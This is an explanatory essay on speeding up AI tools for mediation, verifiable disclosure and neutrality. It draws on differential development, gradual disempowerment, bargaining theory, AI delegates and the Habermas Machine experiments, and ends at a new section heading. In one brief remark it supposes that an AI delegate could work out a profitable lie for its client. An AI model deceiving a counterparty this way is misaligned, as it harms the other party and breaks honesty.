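# AI tools for mediation, private disclosure and provable neutrality: the case for building them first

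## The idea of choosing which AI tools come first

Differential technological progress means deliberately bringing protective or beneficial technologies forward relative to dangerous ones. The idea comes from the study of risks to human survival, where nanotechnology and biological weapons were early examples. Researchers have since applied it within artificial intelligence. Some think AI tools that help people reach agreements, share information safely and rely on a neutral third party should arrive before AI systems that mainly do people's work for them.

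The proposal combines two claims. The first is that people can change the order in which technologies arrive, even where they cannot stop any of them. The second is that AI could slowly take away people's influence over companies, governments and culture, because those institutions will stop needing people.

### Changing the order of arrival

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that it is probably impossible to permanently prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but useless against a self-replicating weapon, because a single breach could be fatal. However, people can influence how fast different technologies develop, and so to some extent which comes first. Bostrom called the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those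 that reduce the hazards of others, "differential technological development". In biotechnology, that means developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostics early, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible. On this view, a development that helps attackers and defenders equally is neutral, unless a country "we identify as responsible" makes it first.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg compared pessimism about technology bans with the historical record. Bans tended to hold where the technology needed large, visible facilities, where few people wanted it, or where one authority could decide and enforce. The 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has worked fairly well. American export controls on strong encryption in the 1990s worked poorly because code crosses borders easily. AI is a mixed case by these criteria. Training the largest models takes data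 centres that are hard to hide, but the incentives to develop AI are strong and there are many developers.

Sandberg also explains why the order of invention matters even if somebody eventually invents everything. Technologies that arrive early attract investment, set standards, shape the law and gain users whom later rivals struggle to win over. In his best example, there was no obvious reason vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and if they had come first, the New World might have escaped its great epidemics.

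In a 2022 preprint, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, including Sandberg, adapted the idea for research funders and regulators. They credited it to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, though he had published his definition earlier, in 2002. They worked within "responsible innovation", a school of technology policy that tries to bring social consequences into research decisions while there is still time to change them. They observed that most such efforts try to shape one technology at a time, and proposed looking at a whole portfolio and using the ways one technology lowers the risk of another.

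Energy illustrates their scheme. Coal power is a risk-increasing technology. Carbon capture is a safety technology, because it modifies the coal plant to make it less harmful. A flood barrier would be a defensive technology, because it reduces the damage without changing the plant. Wind power is what they call a substitute technology, a less risky way to get the same benefit. The tools discussed here would mostly be defensive, because a good mediator might help governments agree on what to do about a dangerous AI system but wouldn't make the system itself safer.

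The scheme works only if someone can both foresee what a technology will do and speed up or delay its arrival. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renamed the principle but kept the conclusion that both are sometimes possible.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, brought the idea to a much wider public. Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, called his version "d/acc". Fortune (2023) described the essay, which is about 10,000 words long, as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, wrote that the "d" stands for decentralized, democratic, differential and defensive. He worried about the dangers and also about the people who would protect us from them. The crypto news site Unchained quotes his complaint about plans that mean "giving a small group of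 people extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best.

That worry sets Buterin apart from Bostrom. In 2002 Bostrom's candidates for acceleration included surveillance, because it makes rules easier to enforce, and superintelligence, because it could advise on policy and shorten other periods of danger. He reasoned that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway. Sandbrink and his colleagues ask whether a technology lowers risk. Buterin also asks who holds power afterwards, and mass surveillance would presumably fail that test even if it lowered risk.

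The principle of ordering is to build protective technologies first, but the hardest part is deciding which technologies are protective, and the principle doesn't specify that. Bostrom wanted superintelligence early because of this principle, and other people now want it late for the same reason. Deciding between them requires a theory of where the danger lies. For mediation and disclosure tools, that theory is gradual disempowerment.

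### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the human participation that kept all three responsive to people. This loss requires neither a malicious actor nor the sudden event found in most stories about dangerous AI, in which a system escapes control or someone uses it to seize power.

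The argument starts from the claim that economies and governments now serve people tolerably well, and that people keep them doing so in two ways. People apply pressure deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. They also have a less visible influence because economies and governments can't run without them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of national income, and about 60% of that income pays for labour, a share that has hardly changed in over a century. A shop stocks coffee because customers have wages, and customers have wages because employers need their work. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, which gave them a reason to run schools and, in many countries, to extend the vote. Even a dictator depends on guards, who sometimes refuse to obey.

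AI could remove the need for human workers. When earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, workers moved on to tasks the machines could not do. If AI can do those tasks as well, workers will have nowhere to move. This can happen without anyone wanting it, because a company that insists on slow human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a government that keeps people in every post fears falling behind its rivals. Even the expectation of this change speeds it up, since firms and students stop investing in skills they think a machine will soon have.

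A state funded by taxes on AI profits then has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and an automated police force carries out orders without hesitation. Kulveit and his co-authors stress that people could become richer every year while having less and less say in decisions. In the worse version, they cannot afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

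People may fail to notice this drift and stop it, partly because each remedy depends on another institution that is drifting too. Suppose the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. That makes up for the economic loss, but citizens now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Companies can spend their new wealth on lobbying and on influencing public opinion. AI also gives states better means to watch people, shape their beliefs and stop protests before they grow. People would therefore find it harder to organise just when they had most reason to. If that is right, anything that makes it easier for large numbers of people to agree and act together is unusually valuable.

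This argument rests on reasoning about incentives, with little direct evidence. The closest thing to a test is the "rentier state", a country that lives on oil or similar income. Political scientists have found that such governments tend to be more independent of their citizens, who pay little tax and take less part in politics. Norway is an exception, with a great deal of oil and a healthy democracy, which suggests that institutions can keep a state responsive to its citizens after its revenue stops depending on them. But Norway still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals, courts and army, so it has experienced only part of the change the argument describes.

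Critics have also proposed that people could keep their share by owning the AI economy, much as a small investor keeps pace with the market through an index fund. But Kulveit and his co-authors point out that England's landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution with enormous wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. One example does not settle the question, but it shows that owners can lose influence when an economy changes quickly.

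They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment", and that AI systems which do exactly what their designers intend would not be enough. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the version of the paper for the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, repeats the admission. They think legal limits on AI would mostly delay disempowerment, since every limit that costs money gives someone a reason to get round it. A few lines near the end of the long paper suggest ways to strengthen human influence, including AI delegates that could argue for a person's interests at machine speed, better democratic procedures, forecasting tools, and tools for collective cooperation and bargaining.

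### Douglas's list

Four months later Raymond Douglas, joint first author of the paper, returned to the question of remedies in a post on the forum LessWrong, where he writes under a shortened name. Raymond D (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, collected things he would like other people to work on, from histories of the printing press to simulated societies of AI agents. One short passage concerned differential progress. AI and other technology, he wrote, would open the door to seven kinds of thing. The post gives only their names. In plain words they are roughly these:

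- Provable neutrality: a way to show, beyond the builder's word, that a system treats the parties by the same rule, so that the outcome does not depend on who they are or who built it. Two neighbours with a boundary dispute might accept a machine's ruling on those terms.
- Superhuman mediation, bargaining and arbitration. An AI mediator proposes terms that the parties are free to reject. An AI delegate negotiates for one of them. An AI arbitrator makes a decision that binds them, usually with a right of appeal to a human.
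- Privacy-preserving disclosure, which lets someone reveal one fact and keep the rest. A tenant could prove that she earns enough for the flat without telling the landlord her salary.
- Synthesis of information on an enormous scale, such as an account of a hundred thousand replies to a public consultation that does justice to the unusual ones.
- Some kinds of automated research, in which AI does part or all of the work of finding things out.
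- Some kinds of human augmentation, meaning technology that raises what a person can understand or do. Bostrom had wanted this early too.
- Mechanisms for coordination and collective decisions, for example a new voting method, or a pledge that takes effect only once a thousand other people have signed it.

Douglas's list was a set of hopes, supported by little more than his expectation that progress in these areas would "make new kinds of governance possible", of the sort that people would need to get through the arrival of very capable AI. He did not say how any item would work, which mattered most, or what might go wrong. He wrote that he did not yet have "much more specific pointers" but hoped to have some soon. He does not seem to have published a sequel arguing for each of the seven items. In 2025 and 2026, the research institute Forethought made a fuller case for speeding up such tools.

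The items are also less alike than a single list suggests. Automated research could speed up work on a vaccine or a weapon, so by Bostrom's reckoning it is neutral at best. Douglas seems to have seen this problem, since he qualifies only research and augmentation with "some kinds of", but he doesn't specify which kinds.

Elsewhere in the post, Douglas guessed that perfectly frictionless trade, with trustworthy AI delegates striking every deal that would leave both sides better off, would greatly weaken many of the catastrophic risks he worries about. He added that it would not remove all of them, because he sees competition as only part of the problem. Technology can also make people self-destructive when nobody gains from it, as some drugs do, and better bargains don't prevent that. The tools on his list apply mainly to conflicts in which people want different things but could still settle,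 and are less useful where what people want is itself changing for the worse.

### Complements, substitutes and public goods

In the same post Douglas complained that the world seems to be aiming for AI agents that replace people, and asked for more that work as complements. An AI system complements people if it makes their contribution more valuable. A pocket calculator is an everyday complement: it does the arithmetic, and a shopkeeper who knows which sums matter gets more done. An AI system substitutes for people if it makes their contribution unnecessary, as a ticket machine does for the clerk behind the window. (This has nothing to do with the "substitute technologies" of Sandbrink and his co-authors, which replace a dangerous machine with a safer one.)

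The same AI tool can complement people or substitute for them, depending on their role in the process. An AI mediator that drafts terms for two divorcing parents to argue over adds to what the parents can do, though it may still put a human mediator out of work. An AI arbitrator that decides the case for them makes a judgment that a person used to make. Whether emphasizing complements would change much in the long run is disputed, since the same advances in AI tend to serve both uses.

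Advocates also think these tools need deliberate help because markets may supply too few of them. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who don't pay. Street lighting is the usual example. A street lamp lights the way home for every resident, whether or not they paid for it, so each would rather the neighbours paid, and without a council or a levy the street may stay dark.

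Parts of the tools on Douglas's list fit this description well. One example is an open protocol, a published set of rules by which programs exchange messages. Email runs on such protocols, and each new user takes nothing from the others. A common format for offers between AI delegates, or for proofs of income, could work the same way. Knowledge about trustworthiness is similar. If independent experts test a mediation system for bias and publish their findings, these are equally useful to everyone who uses the system, at least until the developer changes it.

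Mediation also benefits people outside the deal. When a railway and its union settle without a strike, passengers gain without paying for the mediation. Economists would call this a positive externality, and it too leads to undersupply, because the railway and the union will spend only what the settlement is worth to them. Bostrom described the reduction of existential risk as a global public good. If better bargaining between governments did reduce that risk, nobody on Earth could be excluded from the benefit, and hardly anybody would have paid for it.

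A negotiating assistant is different, because a company can charge for it by the month and refuse to sell it to a competitor. Every session also uses computing power, which costs money. Some of what the customer buys is an advantage over the other side. If the assistant gets a buyer a lower price, the seller receives less. An assistant that only large landlords could afford would leave their tenants worse off than if nobody had one.

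So the public-goods argument applies more strongly to some items on the list than to others. Firms have strong reasons to build negotiating assistants and automate their own research, even without encouragement. It is much less clear who would pay for the shared formats and published tests, or for a version of the assistant that tenants could also use.

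## Why people fail to reach agreements that would benefit them all

Tools for mediation and disclosure can only recover value that people now lose by failing to agree. Economists and political scientists trace most of those failures to four obstacles: the time, effort and money needed to make a deal, facts that only one side knows, promises that nobody can enforce, and the temptation to benefit without contributing. A tool that removes one of these obstacles may do nothing about the others.

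### The cost of making a deal

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist, since a factory owner could in principle do without employees and buy each hour of welding on the open market. His answer, as he recalled in *The Firm, the Market, and the Law* (Coase, 1988), was that using a market has costs, which economists call transaction costs. Buyers and sellers have to find each other, announce their terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. A firm avoids many of these costs by replacing separate bargains with a manager's instructions, and it grows until organising one more task inside costs as much as buying it outside.

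*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) applied the idea to people who harm their neighbours. In one of its cases, the brewing cellar of an English pub, the Jolly Anglers, had a ventilation shaft that opened into a neighbour's well. The neighbour stopped up the well, perhaps because he disliked the smell. In 1890 a court made him open it again, because the pub had used the shaft for more than forty years. Coase thought the economic question was whether cheaper beer was worth more than fresher air, and that the age of the shaft had no bearing on it.

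Suppose the shaft is worth £100 a year to the pub and fresh air is worth £60 to the neighbour. If bargaining costs nothing, the pub keeps its shaft whoever wins in court, because a losing pub could pay the neighbour £80 to put up with the smell. But if negotiating costs £50, more than the £40 the two could gain between them, nobody negotiates, and the ruling determines how much beer gets brewed as well as who pays whom.

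Coase thought that transaction costs prevent many worthwhile bargains, and that the government might do better where smoke affects many people. He also thought that doing nothing would often be cheapest. People often cite him, wrongly, as having shown that private bargains make regulation unnecessary.

AI could reduce some of these costs. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to make searching, communicating and contracting cheaper, but also to create new problems such as congestion and less transparent prices. They leave open the overall effect on welfare. A commenter on the Cosmos Institute blog gave an example of congestion in hiring. Now that anyone can send out hundreds of tailored job applications, employers find it harder to pick the right person. The effort of writing an application used to be useful because employers could learn something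 about the applicant from it.

### Facts that only one side knows

Bargaining can fail even when it takes no time, money or effort. If a bicycle's owner would accept £40 and a buyer would pay £60, any price in between leaves both better off, but neither knows the other's limit. The owner asks for more than £40, the buyer offers less than £60, and sometimes they hold out for too good a price and walk away without a deal.

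Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no set of bargaining rules can fully prevent this. They assumed one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object. Each trader knows their own valuation but only the range and probabilities of the other's. The two valuations are independent, every value within each range is possible, and the ranges overlap, so nobody can tell beforehand whether a sale makes sense. Both traders care only about their expected gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite then looked for a procedure that would meet four conditions:

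- Efficiency: the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never otherwise.
- Honesty: each trader does best by reporting their true valuation, provided the other does too.
- Voluntary participation: nobody who knows their own valuation expects to lose by taking part.
- No outside money: the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

No procedure meets all four. The result covers haggling and sealed bids as well as honest reporting, because of the revelation principle. For any bargaining game in which both sides play their best strategies, a coordinator could ask both for their true valuations in confidence, work out the outcome those strategies would have produced, and impose it. Neither side would have a reason to lie, because the coordinator would already be playing their best strategy for them. An AI mediator could act as this coordinator, so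 the limit applies to it too.

In the standard example, the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Write *g* for the gap between them, value minus cost. Small gaps are more common than large ones, with a density of 1 − *g*. If every worthwhile trade took place, the expected gain would be

$$\int_0^1 g(1-g)\,dg = \frac{1}{6}.$$

Under the best procedure that needs no subsidy, the two trade only when the gap is at least 1/4. The expected gain is then

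$$\int_{1/4}^1 g(1-g)\,dg = \frac{9}{64},$$

or about 84% of the total. The missing trades are the least valuable ones, but there are many of them: about 44% of the deals that would help both sides never happen.

In one simple game, both traders name a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. With valuations between £0 and £100, the seller's equilibrium strategy is to ask for two-thirds of their cost plus £25, and the buyer's is to offer two-thirds of their value plus £8.33. If the bicycle is worth £40 to its owner and £60 to the buyer, the owner asks for about £52, the buyer offers about £48, and they miss a deal worth £20 between them. No other rules would give a higher expected gain in this example without outside money.

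The subsidy would have to be large. Suppose a mediator charges the buyer the seller's stated cost and pays the seller the buyer's stated value. Neither can improve their own price by lying, so both tell the truth and every worthwhile trade happens. But on each trade the mediator loses an amount equal to the whole gain from that trade. Its average loss is 1/6 for every pair it deals with, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that every efficient scheme needs a subsidy of at least that much. An outsider would be paying 1/6 to raise the gains from trade by 5/192, less than a sixth of the subsidy. The money isn't wasted, since it goes to the traders, but it is hard to see who would provide it.

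A mediator that seeks a profit does worse for the traders than one that only breaks even. If the traders can deal only through a broker who maximises their own income, the broker does best in this example by allowing a sale only when the gap is at least 1/2. That halves the expected gains from trade, and the broker takes half of what remains. A company that controlled the only trusted AI mediator in a market would have the same incentive to restrict trade.

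A cleverer mediator can't remove the loss if the parties may lie strategically, because the proof holds "no matter what the rules of their bargaining game might be". A tool that verifies private facts changes the theorem's assumptions. If the bicycle's owner can prove that a dealer has offered £40, and the buyer can prove that the next-best bicycle would cost them £60, a mediator can set the price at £50 without telling either side the other's figure, and the deal isn't lost. *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a study in which about seventy people let AI agents bargain for them, describes such a mediator, which has exact information and does not pass it on.

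Verification also has limits. The owner may be fond of the bicycle, and no document can prove how fond. If only the seller's cost is verified, the mediator can guarantee every worthwhile trade by setting the price at that cost, but then the seller gains nothing and has little reason to disclose it. Some facts also lose their value once disclosed, as the economist Kenneth Arrow observed of information that is for sale.

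### Ways round the theorem

People discussing Forethought's sketches of coordination tools have suggested that the loss might matter less in practice, partly because people often deal with each other repeatedly. A supplier caught exaggerating its costs will struggle to convince the same customer next month. But the customer has to find out the real costs, and a reputation for driving a hard bargain can be worth as much as a reputation for honesty.

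Repeated dealing works best when the two sides link their decisions. If a dairy may claim a high cost on only twenty of its next hundred orders, it will save the claim for orders where its cost really is high. Economists have shown that linking many independent decisions in roughly this way can bring the parties close to full efficiency. This could help a dairy that regularly supplies a supermarket, but not a couple selling their only house, because they have no other sales to link.

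Another suggestion is to negotiate more issues at once. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) shows that, for two people and two different assets, whether this helps depends on who owns what. If each firm holds one of two patents that are worth more together, full efficiency is possible without a subsidy, because each firm will pay more to complete the pair than the other needs for its half. If one firm owns both patents, full efficiency is again impossible without a subsidy. The pattern reverses for assets that are worth less together than separately. Full efficiency is then possible with a single owner, though mainly where owning both can be a burden, as with patents that carry maintenance fees. Adding an issue to a negotiation may therefore make full efficiency possible, or it may leave it impossible.

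The last suggestion is that real people aren't rational enough to find the best lie. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) replaces the ideal traders with people who think only a few steps ahead about what the other side will do. The revelation principle then fails, but the problem survives in another form. If a designer insists on honesty and can see how many steps ahead each trader thinks, a version of the original result still holds. If the designer can't see this, only posted prices keep people honest. Traders can accept or refuse a posted price, but their reports can't change it. In the standard example, a fixed price of 1/2 captures 75% of the possible gains. In any case, designers of AI tools should not count on human limits, since an AI delegate could work out the profitable lie for its client.

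### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon (1995) asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why states fight at all. War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so some settlement should always be better for both. In an example from *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Strongland has an 80% chance of beating Weakville. Suppose they are fighting over land worth 100, and each side would suffer war damage worth 10. On average, fighting would leave Strongland with 70 and Weakville with 10, so both would prefer any division that gives Strongland between 70 and 90.

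Part of Fearon's answer is private information. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told German leaders that Russia would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. They gave the warning little weight, because Russia would have said the same thing if it meant to back down. Three days before the warning, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a state has to do something that a bluffing state would be unlikely to do, such as mobilising its army, but this can itself bring war closer.

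The 1904 war between Russia and Japan shows why states may withhold information that could help them avoid a war. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. Sharing it might have persuaded Russia to compromise, but states rarely reveal what they know about an enemy's weak points, because the enemy can then correct them. A tool that proved an army's strength without revealing its plans could help with this problem, if the two can be separated.

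Fearon's other main explanation, the commitment problem, can lead to war even when neither side has private information. Both sides know of a bargain they would prefer to fighting, but at least one will later have a reason to break it. Suppose two states are evenly matched, but one will be far stronger in ten years. The rising state would gladly promise to keep sharing disputed land equally, since that would spare it a war while it is weak. But once it is strong it can demand more, and no court will stop it. The declining state may therefore attack now. Fearon argues that such preventive wars happen because the rising state cannot guarantee that it will keep its promise, and that a change in power alone would not explain them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the same reasoning to a state that sees a rival about to build superintelligence.

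A better mediator would not help these two states, because they have no trouble finding terms. Inspection tools would help more, by showing quickly when one side breaks its word, but the other side must still be strong enough to respond. Inside a country, courts provide that response, and AI arbitrators might make it cheaper. Another idea is to build the commitment into the agreement. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), AI agents negotiated and carried out their own contracts, but they still performed poorly when the parties' positions differed, as those of the rising and declining states do.

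### Letting others pay

Free riding also hinders deals that benefit many people because, as with the street lamp, each person would rather the others paid. Suppose a hundred households live beside a noisy factory, and each would pay £50 a year for quiet. A silencer costs £2,000 a year and the quiet is worth £5,000 a year to them in total, but each household wants the others to pay for it.

Suppose a project costs £2,000 and would benefit a hundred households. The organisers could ask forty of them for conditional pledges of £50 each, which take effect only when all forty have signed. This removes the risk of paying for a project that doesn't go ahead, but every household would still prefer to be one of the sixty that don't sign. The organisers could instead ask all hundred for £20 each and cancel the project if anyone refuses. Nobody could then free ride, but any household could hold out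 for better terms.

The theory of private information explains why this dilemma is so hard to resolve. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention earlier procedures that achieve honesty and efficiency without a subsidy, but some people may expect to lose by taking part and would stay out if they could. A government can make them join, as it does with a tax. Coase similarly described the state as a kind of "super-firm" because it can give orders where a company would have to bargain. An AI mediator whose terms anyone may reject doesn't have that power.

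### AI delegates that bargain for everyone

Coase doubted that thousands of people could bargain over smoke pollution. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Seb Krier argues that AI delegates could make such bargaining practical across whole societies. Each person would have a delegate that knows their preferences in detail and constantly negotiates with everyone else's. Krier leads the frontier policy development team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity.

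Suppose your child has asthma. Your delegate tells the delegates of passing delivery trucks that there is a fee for driving down your street, and each decides whether to pay you and your neighbours or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the fee falls to zero. Krier thinks this would be better than a ban, which treats essential and frivolous trips alike. Delegates would also help large groups with little power, since the delegates of ten thousand residents could agree almost instantly on a joint price for accepting a factory's emissions.

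Somebody must still decide whether the truck starts with a right to pollute or the family with a right to clean air. Krier accepts this, and would begin with the rights that existing law recognises and leave changes to democratic politics. He treats the choice mainly as a question of who ends up richer, but when people have private information, it also affects how many good deals go through. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer showed in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* that partners who share an asset can sometimes transfer it to whoever values it most, voluntarily and without a subsidy. A part-owner may end up buying or selling, and so has less to gain by exaggerating in one direction. If one side holds the entire right, the two are again a seller and a buyer, as with the bicycle, and each has reason to exaggerate, however easy it is to negotiate.

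Unequal wealth is a harder problem for the proposal. A poor family may accept a low fee because it needs the money, and truck drivers would then choose poor streets. Krier gives a similar example of a farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory. He suggests publicly funded vouchers so that everyone can afford a delegate, and equal votes instead of money for decisions about a community's values. The vouchers would give the family a capable negotiator, but its need for money would still lower the price it accepts. Votes avoid that problem, but somebody has to decide which questions to settle by vote rather than by payment.

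Krier also expects delegates to become cheap and roughly equal in quality, much as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. A commenter on the essay replied that the rich might have stronger delegates that could cheat the payment system or evade its enforcers. The comparison with phones looks weak if more computing power keeps making delegates better at bargaining.

Holdouts are the hardest case, because if a developer needs every house on a street, each owner can demand a very high price. Krier's remedy is a bargaining club, in which owners privately enter the lowest payment they would accept and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone gets the same clearing price, so Krier says that padding your figure wouldn't raise your payment, but it can for the owner whose figure sets the price. Suppose nine owners would accept £10,000 each and the tenth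 £12,000. All ten must agree, so the common payment is at least £12,000. If the tenth owner enters £15,000 and the developer can afford it, that owner gains £3,000.

Large numbers make people honest when they can replace each other. A developer who needs any ten of a hundred similar plots can ignore an owner who asks too much. But if the developer needs every house on a street, each additional owner makes agreement harder, because each has a lowest acceptable price that only they know, and any of them can refuse to sell.

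Krier offers a stronger remedy as a fallback. Owners who habitually overstate their price would pay a regular tax on the figure they claim, and a group that blocked a project would compensate the people who lost by it. These rules might well work, but they make refusal expensive, which weakens the condition that nobody loses by taking part. Someone with authority over the whole street would also have to impose them. Krier keeps a state for such purposes, to define rights, enforce contracts and forbid what nobody should be able to buy, such as the release of a pathogen. He concedes that rulers cannot easily bind themselves, which is Fearon's commitment problem within a single country.

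His case is therefore most convincing for frequent, minor conflicts in which haggling takes more effort than the issue is worth, such as parking, shared car journeys or the office thermostat. He expects people to start using delegates for these conflicts. Easier negotiation is not enough when the obstacle is a hidden fact, a doubtful promise or a determined holdout, and the other tools matter more in those cases.

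| Obstacle | Why the deal fails | Tool said to address it | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction costs | Finding a partner, agreeing terms and checking them costs more than the deal is worth | AI delegates and AI mediators that search, draft and negotiate cheaply | Congestion, and an advantage for people with better delegates |
| Private information | Each side misstates its limit to get a better price | Privacy-preserving disclosure, which lets a mediator rely on verified facts | Preferences that no document can prove, and people who gain nothing by disclosing |
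| Inability to commit | One side will later have a reason to break its promise | AI inspectors, AI arbitrators and contracts that AI agents carry out themselves | Someone must be able to punish a breach |
| Free riding and holdouts | People leave the cost to others, or demand a high price for their consent | Conditional pledges, bargaining clubs and new voting methods | Voluntary schemes let people stay out, and compulsory ones need an authority |

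## AI mediators that help people in conflict find common ground

The best-known AI mediator, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, collects written opinions on a political question from a small group and drafts a statement that all of them might endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reported experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The system is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

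The system is modeled on caucusing, a technique in which a human mediator hears each party in private and then proposes something they might all accept. Participants never address each other, so nobody can shout anyone down, and people may be more willing to admit an unpopular view. But they miss the facial expressions, the tone of voice and the chance to get to know an opponent.

### From five opinions to one statement

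Suppose five people are discussing whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system works in five steps:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion with reasons. The average length in the experiments was 65 words.
2. A language model takes in the five opinions and drafts many candidate statements.
3. Another model, called a personalised reward model, predicts how each person would rank the candidates, given what that person wrote.
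4. A voting rule combines the five predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The participants read the winning statement and write critiques of it. The system then drafts new candidates that take the critiques into account, and runs the election again.

The cycle can repeat, but the experiments stopped after one round of critiques, and each question took about 15 minutes. The experiments used 16 candidate statements per simulated election. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) give 32 as an example in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later discussion of the same system. Participants made the final selection by ranking several statements that had won simulated elections, and then critiqued the one that came top.

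The reward model learned from rankings that earlier participants had given. A ranking is a set of choices between pairs, and training gives each statement a score *r* that makes the real choices likely under this formula:

$$P(\text{the person prefers } s \text{ to } t) = \frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)} + e^{r(t)}}$$

If two statements have the same score, the person is equally likely to prefer either. If one scores a point higher, the person has a 73% chance of preferring it. The score depends on the person's written opinion as well as the statement, so the model can make predictions for people who have never ranked any statements.

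### Why the vote favours compromise

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares the candidates two at a time. Suppose statement A supports lowering the voting age for all elections, B supports lowering it for local elections only, and C supports keeping it at 18. The five people rank them like this:

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A | B | C |
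| Two | C | B | A |
| One | B | A | C |

If only first choices counted, A and C would tie and B would come last. Many ranked elections eliminate the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfer their votes. Here that would remove B, and A would beat C by three votes to two.

The Schulze method instead compares candidates two at a time. B beats A by three votes to two, because both of C's supporters prefer B to A. B also beats C by three to two, because both of A's supporters prefer B to C. A candidate that beats every rival one-on-one always wins under the Schulze method. Sometimes no such candidate exists, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With three candidates, the method then in effect disregards the narrowest of these victories.

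The Schulze method also ensures that adding a near-copy of a statement doesn't hurt its chances, whereas in an ordinary election similar candidates can split the vote and all lose. This matters because a language model asked for sixteen drafts may write several that are almost the same.

But the voting rule gives little protection to a minority facing a solid majority. If three of the five people had put A first, A would have won however much the other two hated it, because rankings record the order of preferences and not their strength. An earlier version of the system did use strength, either by adding up everyone's predicted approval or by considering only the least satisfied person. Tessler and colleagues point out that this requires comparing the strength of one person's feelings with another's, and may reward people who exaggerate. Rankings make exaggeration less useful, but someone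 who understood the system could still misstate their opinion to pull the drafts their way.

### What the experiments found

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and made one randomly chosen member of each group the mediator. The others saw one statement from the AI and one from the human mediator, and preferred the AI's 56% of the time and the human's 44%. In this part of the study, neither the AI nor the human mediator could revise their statement after critiques.

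The difference is real but not large. The AI's statements were longer than the human mediators' (about 126 words against 105), and length affected ratings, but participants still endorsed the AI's statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The AI wrote a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

Critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. To test whether they preferred it simply because they had put work into it, the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the system sometimes did not use them. People ranked the statements higher when the system had used their critiques.

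The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Reading each other's opinions alone had no such effect. However, views converged to a similar degree when a human mediator's statement beat the AI's. The benefit may therefore come from having a mediator, human or AI, hear all sides and write a joint statement. Participants reported no change in their own view in about 60% of rounds.

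Some of this movement was towards the majority, so the researchers checked whether the system had simply ignored dissenters. They converted opinions and statements into numerical vectors and measured where each fell on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the proposal. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share of the group, and 0.36 after the critiques. Dissenters apparently used their critiques to object to a statement that favoured the majority, and the system gave their views somewhat more weight in response.

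The researchers also removed or replaced parts of the system to see which mattered most. In the later paper, Tessler and colleagues credit the simulated election (the predicted rankings and the vote) more than the drafting model's training. For anyone building a mediator, this suggests that writing many drafts and choosing well among them matters more than special skill at writing one. But choosing well took specialised training. The reward model, though small by 2024 standards, predicted people's preferences better than a much larger general-purpose model not trained for the task.

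Finally, the researchers held a virtual citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that runs such events, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine issues, including Brexit, immigration and childcare. Approval of the statements was similarly high, and agreement rose as before. The assembly omitted the expert testimony that real ones usually include. The system also does not check facts, so if a group shares a mistaken belief, it may produce a well-written statement of that belief.

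### From political questions to personal disputes

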